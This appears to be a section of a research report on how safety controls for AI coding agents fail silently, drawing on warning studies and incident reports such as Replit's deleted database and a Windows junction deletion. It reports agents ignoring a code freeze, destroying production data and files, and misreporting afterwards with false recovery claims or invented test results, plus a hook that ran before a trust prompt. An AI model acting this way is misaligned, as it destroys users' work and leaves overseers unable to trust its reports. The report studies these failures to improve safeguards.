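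The design of a warning also affected what people did. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a new Chrome certificate warning that used simpler language and made the safe choice visually prominent. Nearly 30% more of all users who saw it stayed away from the site. The researchers also wanted users to understand the threat, but said they had failed at that. This suggests that a well-designed approval prompt can lead people to act more safely without understanding much more, and that logs of their choices are a poor measure of comprehension.

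Wang and colleagues cite this redesign as a reason to improve approval prompts instead of removing them. A browser can steer everyone away from a site with a bad certificate because leaving is nearly always the safe choice. But users want most of an agent's commands, so a prompt that steered them towards refusal would mainly stop useful work.

Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) later asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after they responded to a real warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and habituation did not stand out as the main problem. This is compatible with the laboratory work, since most people see browser warnings far less often than a developer in manual mode sees approval prompts. But it suggests that fatigue may not explain every careless approval.

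### Two-step verification as an option and as a default

Two-step verification asks for a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, in addition to a password. Google made it available to all users in 2011, but they had to turn it on themselves. It was free and well publicised, and its purpose was easy to explain. In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it.

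In 2021, Google began enrolling people in two-step verification automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million accounts, and it reported that the number of them being compromised had fallen by half. Google hasn't published the method behind that comparison, and it chose accounts that already had a suitable backup, such as a recovery phone number, so the result might not hold for other accounts. But the increase in coverage came from the default, since these people had not enrolled themselves.

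Google chose accounts where it expected the control to work, which avoided locking people out. A vendor could similarly turn on a sandbox by default on machines that have the required packages, and tell the remaining users that they don't have one. Enrolment is easier to verify than a sandbox, though, because the user regularly sees the second step.

### Email encryption that disappears without a message

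Encryption between email servers is the closest measured parallel to an ambient control that loses its context signal. When one server connects to another, the receiving server can announce that it supports encryption. The sending server encrypts the message if it receives the announcement, and otherwise usually sends it as plain text. With this setup, nobody has to turn on encryption for each message, and neither the writer nor the reader gets an error when it is absent.

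*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) covers more than a year of connections to and from Gmail and the mail servers of a million popular websites. The largest providers encrypted mail whenever they could, which protected many people who had never heard of the feature. Only 35% of the more than 700,000 smaller servers had configured encryption successfully.

The researchers also found networks that removed the announcement that encryption was available, so the sending server behaved as if it weren't. In seven countries, this caused more than 20% of the messages arriving at Gmail to travel as plain text. The designers had deliberately made the system fail open, because servers that required encryption could not have exchanged mail with servers that lacked it. This helped encryption spread, but it also left no visible sign when encryption was missing.

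In February 2016, Gmail began showing a broken padlock on messages to or from services that didn't support encryption. Google reported that incoming mail sent over encrypted connections rose by 25% in the next 44 days. Encryption was already spreading, so the icon may not account for the whole increase. Most people who saw the padlock couldn't fix the problem themselves, but they could complain to the companies that ran the servers.

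## Incident reports: which control was missing and how anyone found out

With coding agents, the first sign of a missing control is often the damage itself, whereas Gmail users could see the broken padlock before anything had gone wrong. Most of the public evidence comes from people describing what they lost. We can compare their accounts by asking which control the user expected, whether it was ambient or explicitly invoked, whether it was in force, and what revealed the failure.

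### 290 reports of agents misusing files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were bug reports on GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The count excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

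The reports include 158 in which someone suffered confirmed harm, 49 that demonstrate an attack, and 83 that describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone.

The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Their description of the method doesn't include how often the agent agreed with them on the first 100, so small differences between the counts mean little.

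A report could involve more than one cause. The harness contributed in 218 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of those 105, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script also approves whatever the script contains. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111.

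Neither problem is quite a silent failure, because people who turn on automatic approval know, at least at that moment, that the prompts will stop, and people who approve an opaque command have seen the prompt. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, for example, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (a separate working copy of a repository). The agent then suggested a cleanup, which he approved without scrutinizing it. Within thirty seconds, all 29 of his active worktrees were gone, along with their unsaved changes.

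Lost instructions come closer to silent failure. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped a user's instruction while condensing a long conversation.

Many of the harness failures were coverage gaps. In 77 reports, a rule on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its shell commands. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but not its effect. Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left files exposed inside the boundary. Repeated requests to leave the sandbox led users to turn it off.

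People also switched off working controls. One Cursor user disabled file-deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did (figures are rounded). The study has no category for whether a user wrongly believed a control was on, so it can't show how many of the 290 reports began with that mistake.

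### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it not to change anything.

Lemkin was relying on two controls. The first was the freeze, an explicitly invoked control that existed only as an instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. This failure wasn't silent, since Lemkin probably repeated the instruction because he saw that it wasn't working.

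The second missing control was a separation between test data and live data. SaaStr assumed it existed, but the app used one database for both. Users would normally expect this separation to be ambient, and the app worked without it, so SaaStr had no warning until the live data disappeared. Wang and colleagues blamed a sandbox configuration that allowed writes to production, which suggests the boundary was too loose, while in SaaStr's account there was no boundary.

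The agent's statements were unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that it told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database, but that he did so manually. SaaStr says that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", but that statement is weak evidence of the cause.

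Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post reproduced by SFist (2025) that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, writing that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking changes.

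Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature that gave developers a development database by default. This ambient control is much stronger than the freeze. The planning mode is explicitly invoked, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

The separation also has a coverage gap. Replit warns in its current documentation that an app may use a different database if the developer has added another connection to the project's stored secrets, and suggests asking the agent which connection the code reads. The agent can usually find out by reading the code, but given the events of 2025, a cautious developer might want to check the code as well.

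### A settings file that pointed at production

Before the 87 tables were dropped, the developer had asked for a change involving a single field. Madden adds that the project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as database addresses, pointed at production, and that "nothing in the tool knew or checked".

Development tools commonly read `.env` automatically, so an agent working in that folder can reach whatever database the file names. This is ambient authority in Miller and colleagues' sense, and no ambient control limited it. The developer may have expected the file to name a test database, but Madden doesn't report what they believed or how they discovered the loss. He is also summarising someone else's bug report in a post that promotes Prisma 8. The case is therefore better evidence that a tool can fail to distinguish a live database from a disposable one than of what the developer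 believed.

Prisma's agent detection might not have covered the command that dropped the 87 tables, because Madden doesn't identify that command and the detection may be narrow. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* mentions only `prisma migrate reset`, while Madden writes more broadly of "the most destructive commands".

A later loss came from a command for planning database changes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes a Claude Opus 5 agent that was repairing a personal project and supplied the production address where Prisma expected its disposable shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to production, and most of the content could later be recovered or rebuilt. Madden mentions a developer who, in late July 2026, found every table in a production database empty ten minutes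 into a session, which may be the same event.

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* recommends checking the database's own system tables first, because they show whether the wiped tables are missing or only empty, which can help establish the cause. In the incident it reconstructs, an agent had picked up production credentials from a stray `.env` file. The session transcript contained the exact command and notes showing that the agent thought the operation was read-only, so it would probably have said the command was safe if the developer had asked beforehand.

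### 48,218 files behind Windows links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on Windows in 103 seconds. A Russian-language news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), explains how the deletion happened.

The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed the links into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live files.

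The damage extended to the project's local Git history, which could otherwise have helped restore the files, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the task slightly differently, as rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses stock-options data. All these details come from one developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original post is no longer online, and Antipov says the scale of the loss was not independently confirmed.

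If the developer was using native Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox was unavailable, because on Windows it requires WSL2. Even under WSL2, the sandbox mostly confines writes to the project folder, so its protection would have depended on where the agent started. If the agent had started in the mirror and the live files were elsewhere, the sandbox should have blocked the deletions that reached those files through the links, but it would have allowed them if the agent had started in a folder that contained the live project.

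This limit matters for many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Of the harmful cases whose scope they could establish, 42% reached beyond the project, into system files, personal files or secrets. A sandbox that leaves the whole project writable does little to prevent the other 58%, which stayed inside the project.

A control can also fail if it checks only a link's own path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. Anthropic advises builders to work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may use that location.

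Antipov's report doesn't include the session's permission mode or any control the developer was relying on. If an approval prompt appeared for the script, the developer might have had to read the code and know about the 614 links to see the danger. He learned of the loss after the script had finished, when the agent addressed him by name and told him to stop because it had broken something.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that would reveal such damage earlier. It holds back an agent's changes, shows the user which files they affect, and applies them only if the user agrees. With an ordinary prompt, the user has to guess those effects from a command. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. They left it in place in the other three, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. YoloFS runs on Linux, so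 it wouldn't have helped this developer, and it does little for a user who agrees without reading the list of affected files.

### A project's settings, read before anyone trusted the project

Opening a folder can trigger protection or weaken it. When someone starts Claude Code interactively in an unfamiliar folder, it prompts them to say whether they trust that folder. This is an ambient control that uses the folder as its context signal.

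Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports through its disclosure programme of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file defines a hook. Claude Code used to read these settings at start-up, before showing the trust prompt, so an attacker's hook could run first. According to Anthropic, the other two cases looked similar.

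The control was on, but its question appeared too late. Someone who answered "no" would reasonably have thought that the refusal had protected them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out such a gap during start-up. The project's settings were also ambient, since Claude Code loaded them without being asked. Automatic loading can switch on a team's safeguards, but here it could also run a stranger's code.

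Anthropic fixed each case by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before reading or running the project's configuration. The company advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as cautiously as they would a request from the internet.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the trust question is limited to interactive sessions in folders the user hasn't already trusted. A developer who has trusted a repository may therefore not be asked again when a later update changes the repository's settings. Servers listed in a project's MCP file have their own approval prompt.

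### Comparing the cases

The Replit incident takes two rows because its two controls failed in different ways.

| Case | Control the user expected | Ambient or explicit? | In force? | What revealed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: code freeze | No changes during the freeze | Explicit | Only as an instruction | The agent kept changing code |
| Replit: separate databases | Test work can't reach live data | Ambient | No, it didn't exist | The loss of the live data |
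| 87 tables | Unknown; perhaps a test database in the settings file | Ambient, if so | No | Unknown |
| 48,218 files | Unknown; perhaps deletion of the mirror only | Unclear | No built-in sandbox on native Windows | The agent's message, after the deletion |
| Folder trust | Nothing from the project runs without consent | Ambient | Yes, but too late | Reports to the vendor |

The unknown entries reflect what people leave out of their reports. A developer who has lost a database describes the loss and the command, but seldom records which safeguards they had assumed were on. Those assumptions are the most important information for judging silent failure.

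Lemkin and Masad had opposing interests but agreed that the agent deleted production data, so this is the best-supported fact in the reports of database and file losses. Vendors know their own systems but have reasons to make a fix sound complete. Masad, for example, said that separating the databases would prevent a repeat "categorically", although an app can still use a connection that the developer added. Anthropic's account of the trust flaw is more credible than most vendor statements because the company was describing its own mistake, though it published the account after the fix.

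An agent's own statements are the least dependable way to find out about an incident. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that there were no problems. The developer with the Windows links was fortunate to get a prompt and apparently accurate message from the agent.

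A log of the commands that ran is better evidence than an agent's explanation of them. The developer could work from the count in the script's deletion log, and Wisp's investigators could compare the session transcript with the database's records.

### The failures that nobody reports

A missing control leads to an incident report only if the agent does something the control would have stopped, someone notices the damage and connects it to the agent, and that person decides to publish. SaaStr's shared database was just as dangerous on the eighth day of the project as on the ninth, but SaaStr had nothing to report until the agent caused damage on the ninth.

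In a hypothetical example, two products each have four public reports of damage from a control that was missing without any warning.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the control silently missing | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share in which the agent does damage | 0.5% | 5% |
| Damaging sessions | 50 | 50 |
| Noticed and traced to the agent | 40 | 40 |
| Published | 4 | 4 |

Product A has ten times as many silent failures as product B, but the public record is the same for both. Even if researchers found every report, they couldn't calculate the first row from them without the shares in between. They would also need the total number of sessions to turn that row into a rate.

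The same problem affects comparisons between products. Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor. A product with more users will produce more reports even if its sessions are just as safe. Most of the reports came from GitHub, so products whose users report bugs there are easier to study.

Selection bias probably makes users look more observant than they are. The 83% who noticed harm immediately are a share of the cases that became public with enough detail to classify, and people who never discover a loss can't report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which users remained unaware (8%), which typically involved the silent theft of credentials. Those researchers aren't looking for ordinary mistakes that damage rarely used files.

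Severe losses may also be overrepresented, since people have more reason to write about a wiped database than about a file they restored in a minute. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that users couldn't fully recover. The share among all agent mistakes could be much lower.

Some reports blame the wrong program. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. The evidence, which Bob (2026) called thorough in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live reproduction and checks that seemed to rule out other programs. According to a correction quoted on Hacker News, the user later traced the problem to a tool they had built and left running on the same machine. One commenter there pointed out that turning Claude Code off for ten minutes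 would have shown whether it was the cause.
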